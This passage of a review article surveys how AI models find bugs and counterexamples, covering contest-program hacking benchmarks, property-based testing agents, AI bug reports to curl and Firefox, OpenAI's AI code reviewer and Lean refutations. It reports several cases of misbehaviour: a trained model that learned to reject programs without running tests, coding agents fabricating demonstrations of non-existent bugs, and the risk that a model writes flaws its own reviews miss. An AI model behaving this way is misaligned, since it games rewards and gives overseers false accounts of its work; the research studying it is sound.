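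More surprisingly, showing the models a correct solution hardly helped. A tester with a correct program and a wrong one can run both on random inputs until their outputs differ, which programmers call stress testing. The filter had already removed the programs easiest to break this way, and the models rarely tried it on their own. When Sinha and colleagues told them to use it, most broke fewer programs overall, but they broke 6% of the programs that had resisted every earlier attempt.

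These results date from February 2025, and models have become far better at the task. In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese site where users can "hack" each other's accepted programs by submitting an input that breaks them. Their hard set has 1,046 programs that passed all the standard tests before a user broke them. By their count, only 42 of REFUTE's 324 programs had bugs as well hidden. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model they tested, broke 44% of the hard set with one attempt per program.

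*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same programs. GPT-5.5 broke 77% and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67%. GPT-OSS-120B, an older model tested in both studies, broke 20% each time, so the two set-ups seem comparable. Deng and colleagues also used 479 easier programs from the same site and 600 wrong solutions to the 2026 problems of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). Across all the programs, GPT-5.5 broke 81.5% and Opus 4.8 broke 75.7%. The programs aren't the ones in REFUTE, so these figures don't show exactly how much models have improved from 9%. But the programs behind GPT-5.5's 77% had all passed the standard tests, so it's unlikely that they were simply easier.

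Repeated attempts raise recall further. Xu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro up to 100 attempts at each of 100 hard programs, and it broke 93 of them. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance on every program, five attempts would have broken about 95%. The programs evidently differ a lot in difficulty, as in Han's model of repeated checks. The surviving programs mostly had bugs that only very specific inputs trigger, or made random choices while running, which makes it hard to prepare an input against them.

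Xu and colleagues estimate that checking the site's 100,000 or so yearly submissions with many attempts each would cost about $100,000, compared with less than $500 for running the ordinary tests. Deng and colleagues estimate that the text a model generates to check one program costs about 29 cents for GPT-5.5 and $1.13 for Opus 4.8. They also trained a small open model, ARBITER, to do the job for less than half a cent per program. Training raised the share of programs it broke from 40.6% to 62.7%.

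In their first attempt at training, the researchers rewarded the model for correct verdicts. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model learned to favour rejection and almost stopped running tests. Its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The researchers then changed the reward so that correctly rejecting a program earned only 0.05 points out of 1, while an input that broke the program earned another 0.75.

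A working counterexample proves that a program is wrong, but the falsifier's explanation of the bug may still be incorrect. Three competitive programmers read 400 of ARBITER's explanations. The counterexample worked 72% of the time when the explanation was correct and 10% of the time when it was wrong or empty.

### Correct programs that fail the check

REFUTE and the hacking sets of Xu and colleagues contain only wrong programs, so a system that rejected every program in them would always be right. The olympiad set of Deng and colleagues also includes 300 correct programs. In the easier divisions, GPT-5.5 rejected 3% of the correct programs and Opus 4.8 rejected 6%. In the harder divisions, they rejected 20% and 32%.

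Two thirds of the programs in this set are wrong, and the same false alarm rate would do more damage if fewer were. If only 100 of 1,000 programs were wrong, GPT-5.5 would flag about 96 of them along with 176 correct ones at its rates for the harder divisions, a precision of 35%. Ignoring every rejection that lacks a working counterexample would remove these false alarms, but checking a counterexample requires a trusted way to tell that the program's output is wrong. Contest organisers can use a reference solution for this, but people who ask an AI system for a new program usually don't have one.

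An AI system may have to write the checks as well, and then those checks need testing too. The agent in *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts by attacking its own tools. Its validator tests whether an input is legal. The agent feeds it illegal inputs that it might accept, such as a list longer than the problem allows, and unusual legal inputs that it might reject, such as a list with one element. Its checker assesses whether an output is right, which takes some care when a problem has several right answers. The agent gives it plausible wrong outputs and right outputs that differ from the reference solution's. Whenever an attack succeeds, the agent repairs the tool. A second model reviews the examples that the agent uses to correct the checker, because the agent could be mistaken about which outputs are right. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on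 hard problems.

Only then does the agent attack submissions. An attack counts as a success if

- the validator accepts the input,
- the official solution handles it correctly, and
- the submission under attack fails on it.

So CodeHacker still relies on an official solution for the final verdict.

The agent's targets were programs that pass the tests of an existing benchmark but fail the contest's official ones. It broke 65% of them when it ran on DeepSeek V3.2, 51% on GPT-5-Mini and 36% on Gemini 3 Flash. Without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek's rate dropped to 24%. Shi and colleagues then added the breaking inputs to the test suites of a benchmark called CodeContests+:

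| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs rejected, one right answer | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| Wrong programs rejected, custom checker | 84.0% | 96.05% |
| Correct programs accepted, one right answer | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Correct programs accepted, custom checker | 96.6% | 96.4% |

The new inputs caught about three quarters of the wrong programs that had previously passed. But the agent made these inputs to break particular submissions. If the evaluation includes the same submissions, recall on new programs will be lower. Shi and colleagues attribute the slight drop in accepted programs to hidden bugs in programs thought to be correct. This is plausible, since experts inspected 600 of the new inputs and found all of them valid. This explanation doesn't account for the roughly 4% of supposedly correct programs that fail even without the new inputs.

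Repairing the validator slightly lowered recall at first, from 82.18% to 82.08% on the problems with custom checkers, because a few wrong programs had failed the old tests only on illegal inputs.

The stricter tests also lowered the scores of language models that write programs. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% of problems solved to 81.6%, and the weakest of the five models and settings lost 3.5 percentage points. The drops come from AI-written programs that a standard benchmark had counted as correct.

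A simpler method can also do well when reference solutions and known wrong submissions are available. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes contest tests built from small cases, large random inputs and stress testing. The tests flagged 92.45% of a selection of failed submissions and passed all the accepted ones. By contrast, random tests broke only 14% of the programs in REFUTE's filtering round, so the choice of wrong programs can matter more than the choice of falsifier.

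Checks that AI agents write from scratch tend to be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) compared such checks with trusted ones in 36 configurations, and in all of them the agents' checks were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejections analysed came from checks that rejected everything. The agents had often tested their checks, but either only on solutions that met the unjustified conditions they had built in, or without confirming that a valid solution would pass. Many of these cases came from a GPT-6 model, so better models haven't eliminated the problem. CodeHacker feeds its tools valid but unusual examples to catch such false rejections.

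### Is breaking a program easier than writing one?

REFUTE suggests that finding a bug in a program can be harder for a model than writing a correct program. One model could solve about 48% of the problems but break fewer than 9% of the wrong solutions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, argue that writing a good test takes at least as much reasoning as writing the program. In their set-up, a test consists of an input and the right output for it, so the model has to understand the problem well enough to solve it, at least for that input, and also spot the flaw in somebody else's code.

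The first half of this argument only applies if the falsifier has to supply the right output. In most contest experiments a reference program does that. Xu and colleagues tested the same models on both tasks, with a reference program to confirm the hacks, and every model they tested broke programs more often than it solved problems:

| Model | Problems solved | Wrong programs broken, easy set | Wrong programs broken, hard set |
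|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.8% | 61.4% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.6% | 50.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 12.1% | 9.0% |

This comparison isn't fair either. The problems to solve include all of the site's original contests, some of which are extremely hard, while the programs to break come from a narrower set. REFUTE has the opposite bias, since it excludes programs that random tests can break. REFUTE's 48% is also estimated from a rating rather than measured on those problems.

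There is probably no general rule for whether breaking a program is easier than solving the problem it was written for. If a program crashes on a list with one element, someone with no idea how to solve the problem can break it. But some programs compare long texts by computing a short numerical fingerprint of each, which takes a few lines of code. Breaking such a program requires two different texts with the same fingerprint, and finding them can take advanced number theory or an enormous number of random tries. CodeHacker has a special module for finding such texts. It was needed for about 0.4% of the submissions and broke all of them.

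Falsifying a program is harder without a reference program to compare it with. A model that can solve the problem can write its own solution and compare the two on random inputs, but as Deng and colleagues point out, a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. The alternative is to specify exactly what counts as a correct output, and models are much worse at that than at programming. In *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 contest problems, the best model wrote correct code for 97.5% of them but a correct formal specification for only 57.2%. Part of the gap may be because the specification language is much rarer than ordinary code. Still, when nobody has independently solved the problem an AI-written program addresses, most of the difficulty of falsifying the program may be in obtaining an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct. The experiments behind GPT-5.5's impressive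 figures provide one.

### How natural are planted bugs?

A bug that someone plants on purpose may be easier or harder to find than an accidental one. When Li and colleagues trained a test writer on faulty programs, they had a language model try to solve each problem many times and kept the wrong attempts that passed the current test. Asking the model to write code with a subtle bug would have taken little effort, but they feared that the test writer would learn to detect artificial flaws.

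Jing and colleagues planted their bugs and defend this on several grounds. Nearly all the bugs belong to classes common in open-source software, the largest being off-by-one and other boundary errors (18%). As with real bugs in released software, the library's own tests didn't catch them. Four closely match bugs that developers had found and fixed in the real libraries, though the researchers call these matches illustrative and didn't check the rest systematically. They also cite a 2014 study by Just and others, which found that tests that catch more artificial bugs tend to catch more real ones.

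That correlation supports using planted bugs to rank falsifiers, but it is weaker evidence that Sonnet 4.6 would find 83% of real bugs. Jing and colleagues excluded bugs that depend on files, network connections or the clock, which cause many problems in practice and would lower recall if included. They also discarded or redesigned problems if two reference models both found every bug in one run, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of suitable bugs. These choices shift the figure in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

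Contest submissions avoid the problem of artificial bugs but are unusual in other ways. They are short, come with an exact specification, and mostly contain human mistakes. Xu and colleagues note that AI-written code may go wrong differently. Deng and colleagues' olympiad set includes programs by five language models and five people, but their main results combine the two groups, so they don't show whether AI-written bugs are harder to expose.

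Collections of known bugs also leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. Xu and colleagues took 5,060 submissions that had passed all the standard tests and every extra test that users had added over the years. After many attempts, GPT-OSS-120B found failing inputs for more than 10% of them. The rate across the whole site is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately favoured problems on which users had already found many bugs.

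## Reports of bugs in working software

Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a web browser or a database, so trials on software that people already use can measure a falsifier's precision but not its recall.

### An agent that picks its own properties

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran an AI agent on 100 popular Python packages without planting any bugs. The agent is a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which used the model Claude Opus 4.1. It follows six steps:

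1. Work out whether the target is a file, a module or a single function.
2. Read the code, its documentation and the code that calls it.
3. Propose properties that the code explicitly claims to have.
4. Write property-based tests for these properties.
5. Run the tests and question each failure. The agent asks whether the failure can be reproduced, whether real callers could pass such an input, and whether the code promises the property at all. If the failure looks like a false alarm, the agent goes back to step 4 and changes the test.
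6. Report the remaining failures, each with a short script that reproduces it and sometimes a fix.

The agent wrote 984 reports on 933 modules. Two of the researchers each reviewed the same 50 reports and then settled their disagreements. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be valid and worth reporting to the maintainers.

The reviewers often disagreed at first, with a kappa of 0.31 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They weren't experts on most of these packages, and a failing test often doesn't show what the programmers intended. For example, the agent found that a date library sometimes puts Easter on a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the dates belong to a different calendar, though they admitted it was confusing. The researchers reported this and four other bugs,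 three of which now have merged fixes. One of the three was in NumPy, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did.

Claude Opus 4.1 also scored every report out of 15. Of the 21 reports with full marks, 18 were valid, and 17 of those were worth reporting. If about half of the 984 reports were valid, a maintainer who read only those 21 would see few false alarms but miss more than 96% of the valid reports.

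The whole run cost $5,474 in model fees, or $5.56 per report. As 56% of the reviewed reports were valid, a valid bug cost about

$5.56 / 0.56 ≈ $9.93

This figure is rough. The confidence interval alone runs from $8 to $13. The 50 reports also came only from the 80% that the model had scored highest on an earlier scale. If none of the remaining 20% were valid, the cost would rise to about $12.40. If only bugs worth reporting are counted, the cost is about $17, even without that correction.

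None of these figures includes the time people spend reading reports. Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, or $36 per finding. At that rate, a valid bug in the Python study would cost about $74, mostly for human labour.

### Where the oracle comes from

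*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, two each from deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers and engines that run language models. Most of these programs take text in their own language, such as a database query or a C program, so the agent has to generate valid text and know what the program being tested should do with it.

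A database has no reference solution, so the agent has to construct an oracle. In 78% of the tests, it took the property from the program's documentation. Most of the oracles were of three types.

A **contract oracle** (54% of tests) checks a single output against a condition or against an answer that the test computes. The program cronie runs jobs at scheduled times. According to its manual, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day, starting on Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules, compared the model's predictions with the times that cronie listed, and found that cronie also listed midnight on a Monday.

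A **differential oracle** compares the output with that of an independent implementation, which can be another function in the same program (19%). In the PostgreSQL database, one function returns the value in the nth row of a group. The agent used a second function to fetch the whole group as a list, picked out the nth element and found cases where the two results differed.

A **metamorphic oracle** compares two runs whose inputs differ in a known way (21%). For example, an engine's response to a prompt shouldn't depend on which other prompts it is handling at the same time. The test can check this without a correct response to compare against.

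Most of the test failures were false alarms. Naziri and colleagues classified 30 randomly chosen failures and found that nine revealed real bugs (30%, confidence interval 17% to 48%). They counted a failure as false if, for example, the test expected behaviour that the documentation doesn't specify.

The researchers filtered much more heavily before contacting maintainers. After an AI agent discarded apparent false alarms, they read and reproduced each remaining candidate. They also excluded known bugs reported before the model's training data ended, which the model might have remembered. They sent 180 reports, of which 44 duplicated bugs that other people had reported after that date. Of the other 136, maintainers confirmed 65, rejected 3 and had not yet ruled on 68.

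The precision of these 136 reports is therefore between 48% and 98%, depending on how maintainers rule on the pending ones. Maintainers confirmed 96% of those they ruled on, but they may have dealt with the clearest cases first. These figures also measure the agent, the AI filter and the human readers together, so they are weak evidence about the reports a maintainer would get from the agent alone.

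### Hidden behaviour and compiler crashes

Some documented behaviour is hard to test because the program doesn't display it. The cronie manual explains which lines of a schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it has read a particular line, so a tester could try many lines without noticing a misreading. The agent got around this using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. It wrote a file with 1,000 settings followed by the line in question. One more setting would exceed the limit, so an error message means that cronie took the last line for a setting, and no error means that it took the line for a job.

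The tests also miss other kinds of bugs. For example, the PostgreSQL test discards any query that the server rejects, so it can't detect when the server wrongly rejects a valid query.

Fuzzers are older tools that feed a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and usually watch for crashes. Naziri and colleagues compared two of them, MetaMut and GrayC, with the agent's tests on the compilers GCC and Clang. In 12 hours on each compiler, MetaMut found 23 crashes, while GrayC and the agent's tests found 4 each. The fuzzers found none of the agent's four crashes.

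The main reason for the lack of overlap is probably that the tools test different things. The fuzzers are designed to reach as much of the compiler as possible, and the agent's tests covered only 73% to 79% as many code branches as MetaMut did. The agent concentrated on 30 documented features per compiler and checked whether each worked as described. It found crashes only by accident, as when one test compared two ways of passing values to a function and Clang crashed when one of the values had a particular numeric type. With only four crashes and one run per tool, the lack of overlap may also be partly luck. On the deep learning library PyTorch, the agent and a fuzzer did find the same crash.

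Of the agent's 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results from a program that kept running normally, so fuzzers that look only for crashes would have missed them.

### Demonstrations that run

A model that only reads code often sees just part of a program and has to guess the rest. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI-generated report about curl. The code checks that some text will fit in a 40-byte space, then immediately copies it there with `strcpy`, a function notorious for writing past the end of the space it is given. The copy can only overflow if the function that supplies the text misstates its length or leaves off the marker that ends it, and curl's real function does neither.

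To trigger the overflow, the reporter would have had to replace that function with a broken one. Anyone who looked at the demonstration would have seen this unrealistic assumption, which is easy to miss in a written report.

AI agents often claim to have demonstrated bugs that don't exist. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyPoC*, gave two coding agents 96 true and 96 false bug reports and asked them to write a program or input that triggers each bug, or reject the report. Claude Code produced a supposed demonstration for 96% of the false reports, and OpenAI's Codex did so for 85%. The researchers threw out demonstrations that only imitated the software instead of running it, or that failed for an unrelated reason.

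Their own system, AnyPoC, splits the work between three agents. The first checks the report's claims against the code. The second writes and runs a demonstration. The third reruns it in a fresh environment, without seeing the second agent's reasoning, and judges whether a real user or attacker could cause the same thing. AnyPoC rejected 85% of the false reports when built on Claude Code and 96% when built on Codex. It cost about twice as much as the plain agents, at $5.02 and $2.61 per report.

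AnyPoC had already rejected half of the false reports in earlier use, which favours it in this test. It still rejected 83% and 98% of the other half, which came from the projects' public bug trackers. The demonstrations explain only part of this success. On average, the first agent made 72% of the correct rejections just by checking the report against the code, while the last agent made only about 7%.

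A maintainer who ignored every report without a demonstration would also miss many real bugs, especially ones that are difficult to set up. AnyPoC produced a valid demonstration for about 65% of the true reports, and for only about half of those from the bug trackers.

True reports were much rarer in actual use than in this experiment. In one batch of 1,214 AI-generated reports, only 48 were true, or about 4%. This table applies the error rates from the experiment to 1,000 reports of which 40 are true:

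| | True reports with a valid demonstration | False reports that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 18 | 920 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 26 | 140 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 25 | 40 |

AnyPoC removes most of the work, but people still have to sort the remaining reports. In the full trial on 12 large programs, three of the researchers used it to reduce about 2,700 reports to 121 new bugs. Developers had confirmed 108 of them, and the other 13 were pending.

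### What maintainers found

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had tried asking older models such as GPT-4 to read risky code, but false alarms made this impractical, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Early in 2026 Anthropic began sending Mozilla inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla soon asked for all of them in bulk, without anyone checking them first. This was practical because the small test cases let Mozilla's security team reproduce each problem quickly, as SC Media reported. Of the 112 reports, 22 led to published security vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

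Mozilla then built its own system, which writes and runs test cases to check each suspected bug. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 security bugs that the system had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Many of these bugs are unusually easy to confirm, because a tool called AddressSanitizer reports when a program uses memory that it shouldn't. Mozilla treats such errors as serious without working out whether an attacker could exploit them. The 271 bugs are only those that Mozilla fixed, so we can't calculate the system's precision or recall from that number.

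The curl maintainers have a harder decision, because they try to separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities, along with scripts to reproduce them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

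The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner's precision is 91% if its reports are judged as bugs and 11% if they are judged as vulnerabilities. The second figure would have been somewhat higher a year earlier, since curl has recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. A script that reproduces a problem shows how the program behaves, but people still have to decide whether the behaviour is wrong and whether it matters.

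Better reports haven't reduced the maintainers' workload. The curl project closed its bug bounty in February 2026 because of a flood of worthless AI-generated reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that such reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that a reporter can now get a good reproduction script with a prompt or two. But by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). A plausible report takes longer to assess than an obviously invented one. Since late October, the project has asked people to file less serious vulnerabilities publicly so that outsiders can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg calls this part of a survival strategy.

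The history of curl also shows that when a scan finds few vulnerabilities, it may have missed many. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a May 2026 scan with Claude Mythos Preview that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the curl team accepted one after hours of work. According to AISLE (2026), a company that sells a competing tool, the announcement prompted others to look, and a later release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg confirms that AISLE's engineers found 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year.

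### AI reviewers at OpenAI

OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every code change that its own engineers propose. In a post from December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision. They expected engineers to bypass a reviewer that raised too many false alarms. The reviewer should comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

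P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

If p is the probability that the comment is correct, this becomes

p > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20 through lost trust and needless changes. The reviewer should comment if it is more than 30/80, or 37.5%, sure. If the bug would waste four hours, 12% confidence is enough. If the bug would waste only five minutes, even a correct comment isn't worth making.

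When OpenAI trains a model to write code, however, a false alarm takes up no engineer's time, so the company prefers automatic checks that catch as many errors as possible, even if they raise more false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that many false reports come from guesses about missing code.

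OpenAI's engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a revision, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. These percentages are only a rough guide to precision, because an engineer may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. In a talk with the same title as the post, Trębacz describes dismissing comments as wrong and discovering only after an hour's work that they were right. Even experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs.

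The company also measured recall, but only on problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test excluded bugs that the earlier model missed. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computing time, its recall fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people. The reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz warns that the model could learn to write code with flaws that its own reviews don't catch.

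Some engineers have begun to treat a review without comments as proof that code is safe. This is especially risky with a reviewer designed to avoid false alarms, because it also leaves out possible problems when its confidence in them is low.

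## Mathematical statements and machine-checked refutations

The scripts that came with curl's bug reports showed what the program did, but the maintainers still had to decide whether the behaviour was wrong. In mathematics, a computer can settle whether a refutation is valid once somebody has written the claim in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic.

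A formal refutation consists of a counterexample, called the witness, and a proof that it contradicts the claim. For the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n, the witness is 40 and the proof is a line of arithmetic. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example, the claim that every continuous function is differentiable, meaning that its graph has a definite slope at every point. The witness is the absolute value function, whose graph has a corner at 0. A computer can't confirm this by testing individual numbers, because the function has to be continuous at infinitely many points, but it can check a written proof that covers all of them.

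In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a language model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture was that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant of its derivatives is a nonzero constant. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) reports that a computer can check the counterexample in seconds, and that within hours people had verified it in the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle. They used a formal statement of the conjecture registered beforehand, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the counterexample.

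### Small cases and random values

Isabelle has an older counterexample finder called Nitpick, published in 2010. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that Nitpick translates a claim into a simpler logic and looks for a finite case that breaks it. It searches with a SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false values that meets a long list of conditions.

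Checking the operations on a two-element set is enough to refute the claim that every associative operation is commutative. An operation ∗ is associative if (a ∗ b) ∗ c always equals a ∗ (b ∗ c), and commutative if a ∗ b always equals b ∗ a. On a set of two elements, an operation is a table with four entries, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 operations. One of them always returns its left input. It is associative because both groupings give a, but it is not commutative because a ∗ b is a while b ∗ a is b, and these differ when a and b differ.

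The number of tables grows to 19,683 for three elements and to about 4.3 billion for four. A SAT solver can rule out most of them without trying each one, but the search still becomes impractical as the sets grow. A search through finite sets also can't refute a claim that fails only for infinite sets, however much computing power it uses. One such claim is that if a function from a set to itself never gives two inputs the same output, then every element of the set is an output. This is true for every finite set but false for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, where the function that adds 1 never gives 0.

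Plausible, a tool for Lean, works more like QuickCheck, drawing random values and evaluating the claim on each. The prime formula fails for 14 of the whole numbers below 100, so twenty random draws have about a 95% chance of finding a failure. This only works if the tool can generate suitable values and compute whether the claim holds for them. Random testing can't check the claim about continuous functions, because computing a function at finitely many points doesn't show whether it has a slope everywhere.

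Li and colleagues argue that such tools work poorly on much of mathematics because its statements range over functions, sets and other complex objects. Ammanamanchi and colleagues add that Lean's richer type system makes Nitpick's method hard to transfer. A language model can propose a witness for almost any kind of claim. Its proposals are often wrong, but the kernel will reject any invalid proof.

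### Theorems with a condition removed

Training a model to refute claims requires many false claims that are not obviously false. Li and colleagues made them by taking 321,929 theorems that already had formal proofs and removing one condition at a time. About four fifths of the theorems were intermediate steps from AI-written proofs.

Removing a condition from a theorem can make it false. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but 2 is a counterexample if we remove "greater than 2", and 4 is a counterexample if we remove "prime". Researchers used this procedure to produce 575,039 candidate false statements, with less than a second of computing per original theorem. Some of the candidates are still true, because the researchers removed only conditions that the original proof used, and a proof can use a condition that the theorem doesn't need.

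One small model, based on Qwen3 8B, proposes a witness, and a second, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, writes the Lean proof. In each round of training, the models attempt thousands of candidates and then learn from their successes. On hard problems there are hardly any successes to learn from, so Li and colleagues added a second reward. The reasoning behind it is as follows:

1. The original theorem is that H₁ and H₂ together imply C.
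2. After removing H₁, a counterexample must satisfy H₂ and violate C.
3. If it also satisfied H₁, the original theorem would force C to be true.
4. So every counterexample violates H₁.

A proof that the witness violates the removed condition earns 0.2 points, and a proof that it is a counterexample earns another 0.8. In the example without "greater than 2", the number 1 would earn only the 0.2 points, because it is not greater than 2 but is also not prime. It isn't a counterexample, but it is closer to being one than 17 is. The models refuted about 49% of 3,000 held-out candidates on the first attempt with both rewards, compared with 43% with the main reward alone.

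Lean checks the proof that a counterexample exists, but the prover can use a different witness from the one the first model proposed. The first model may then get positive feedback for a bad idea.

Li and colleagues also collected three sets of formal statements to refute. The first comes from textbooks of counterexamples, the second from steps in attempted AI proofs, and the third from possibly incorrect machine translations of mathematical problems into Lean. The table gives the number of statements refuted, with the best result from any other model in brackets.

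| Source of the statements | Total | First attempt | Within nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample textbooks | 1,058 | 222 (127) | 302 (224) |
| Steps in AI proofs | about 3,000 | 213 (144) | 295 (234) |
| Translated problems | about 3,000 | 174 (111) | 313 (249) |

The sets contain errors and nobody knows how many of their statements are false, so these numbers don't measure the models' recall. Still, the drop from 49% on held-out candidates to 21% on textbook problems and 6% to 7% on the other two sets suggests that statements made false by removing a condition are easier to refute than natural mistakes. The comparison doesn't include any frontier models from 2026, which would probably do much better.

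Most of the improvement came from training the prover. On the textbook problems, training only the model that proposes witnesses raised the first-attempt success rate from 14.1% to 15.2%, while training only the prover raised it to 19.1%. This comparison may understate the value of good witnesses, since an untrained prover often doesn't use them.

### Numerical counterexamples in machine learning

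Many claims in machine learning can be tested numerically before anyone tries to formalize them. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a system that does this. A language model first judges a claim true, false or uncertain and explains why. A program then searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the model can correct its verdict and repair the claim, and the program tests the repaired version. If it finds none, the model may reconsider a verdict of "false".

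Gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill to lower a function, gives a simple example of a repair. Suppose someone claims that on f(x) = x²/2, any positive step size below 3 lowers the function at every step, except at the minimum. The slope at x is x, so a step of size s moves from x to x − sx. With s = 2.5, the method moves from 1 to −1.5, and the function rises from 0.5 to 1.125. Changing the limit from 3 to 2 makes the claim true.

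Feedback from the search improved accuracy or left it unchanged for all seven language models tested on 50 claims from 25 areas of machine learning and optimization. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, old model, went from 39 correct verdicts (78%) to 47 (94%). A stronger model would make fewer mistakes for the search to correct.

A counterexample refutes a claim unless it is the result of a rounding error. A search that finds no counterexample supports the claim only if it was a severe test in Mayo's sense, and the developers report that the system's reliability depends on the quality of the search. The search found no counterexamples to any of the benchmark's 25 reference repairs, but this doesn't prove them.

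### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Leech and colleagues classed only 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release as counterexamples, and the rest were mainly proofs. If Lean has checked a proof, the formal statement is proved, so a falsifier has no errors left to find in the argument. It can still check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues report that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed this match for the results with complete Lean certificates.

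A single minus sign can make a formal statement differ from the informal one it is meant to express. In ordinary arithmetic, (n − 1) + 1 = n is true for every whole number n. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. For n = 0, the left side becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and the equation fails. A falsifier that reports n = 0 has refuted the formal statement, but the informal statement is still true.

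The same convention can also make a false sentence provable. For example, "a − b is never negative" is true in Lean's natural numbers, where 2 − 3 = 0, but false in ordinary arithmetic. Lean also defines division by zero as zero and, over the real numbers, the square root of −1 as zero. These definitions are harmless if you know about them, but a translator who forgets them can change a claim without noticing.

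AI systems write formal statements that compile much more often than they write ones that are faithful to the original mathematics. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5, translate the 1,966 exercises of an algebra textbook into Lean. Codex could retry after reading Lean's error messages, and it got at least one statement to compile for 95.5% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 51% of its files faithful, 38% partly faithful, 6% unfaithful and 5% vacuous. A vacuous statement is true only because its conditions can never be met or its conclusion has no content. Nobody compared these verdicts with those of experts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Lee and colleagues had at least two people check every statement in their published dataset, and this checking took more work than any other stage.

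Li and colleagues made a mistake of this kind in an early draft of their paper. One of their theorems concerns a sequence of numbers in which x(14) is not 523 if x(13) is not 420. Once the condition on x(13) is removed, a counterexample must have x(14) = 523. The draft instead required x(14) ≠ 523, and one of the models found a sequence with x(14) = 0, which is not a counterexample. They corrected the example after a reader noticed the error, but don't say whether it affected their experiments.

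### Defects in formal benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such mistakes in five widely used collections of Lean problems, including several versions of some collections. The 13 versions contained 10,318 problems in total. Their static checks examine the statements without trying to solve the problems. For example, when a check finds a − b in the natural numbers, it tries to prove from the problem's conditions that b is no larger than a, and issues a warning if it can't. It would flag (n − 1) + 1 = n, but not the same equation with the condition that n is at least 1.

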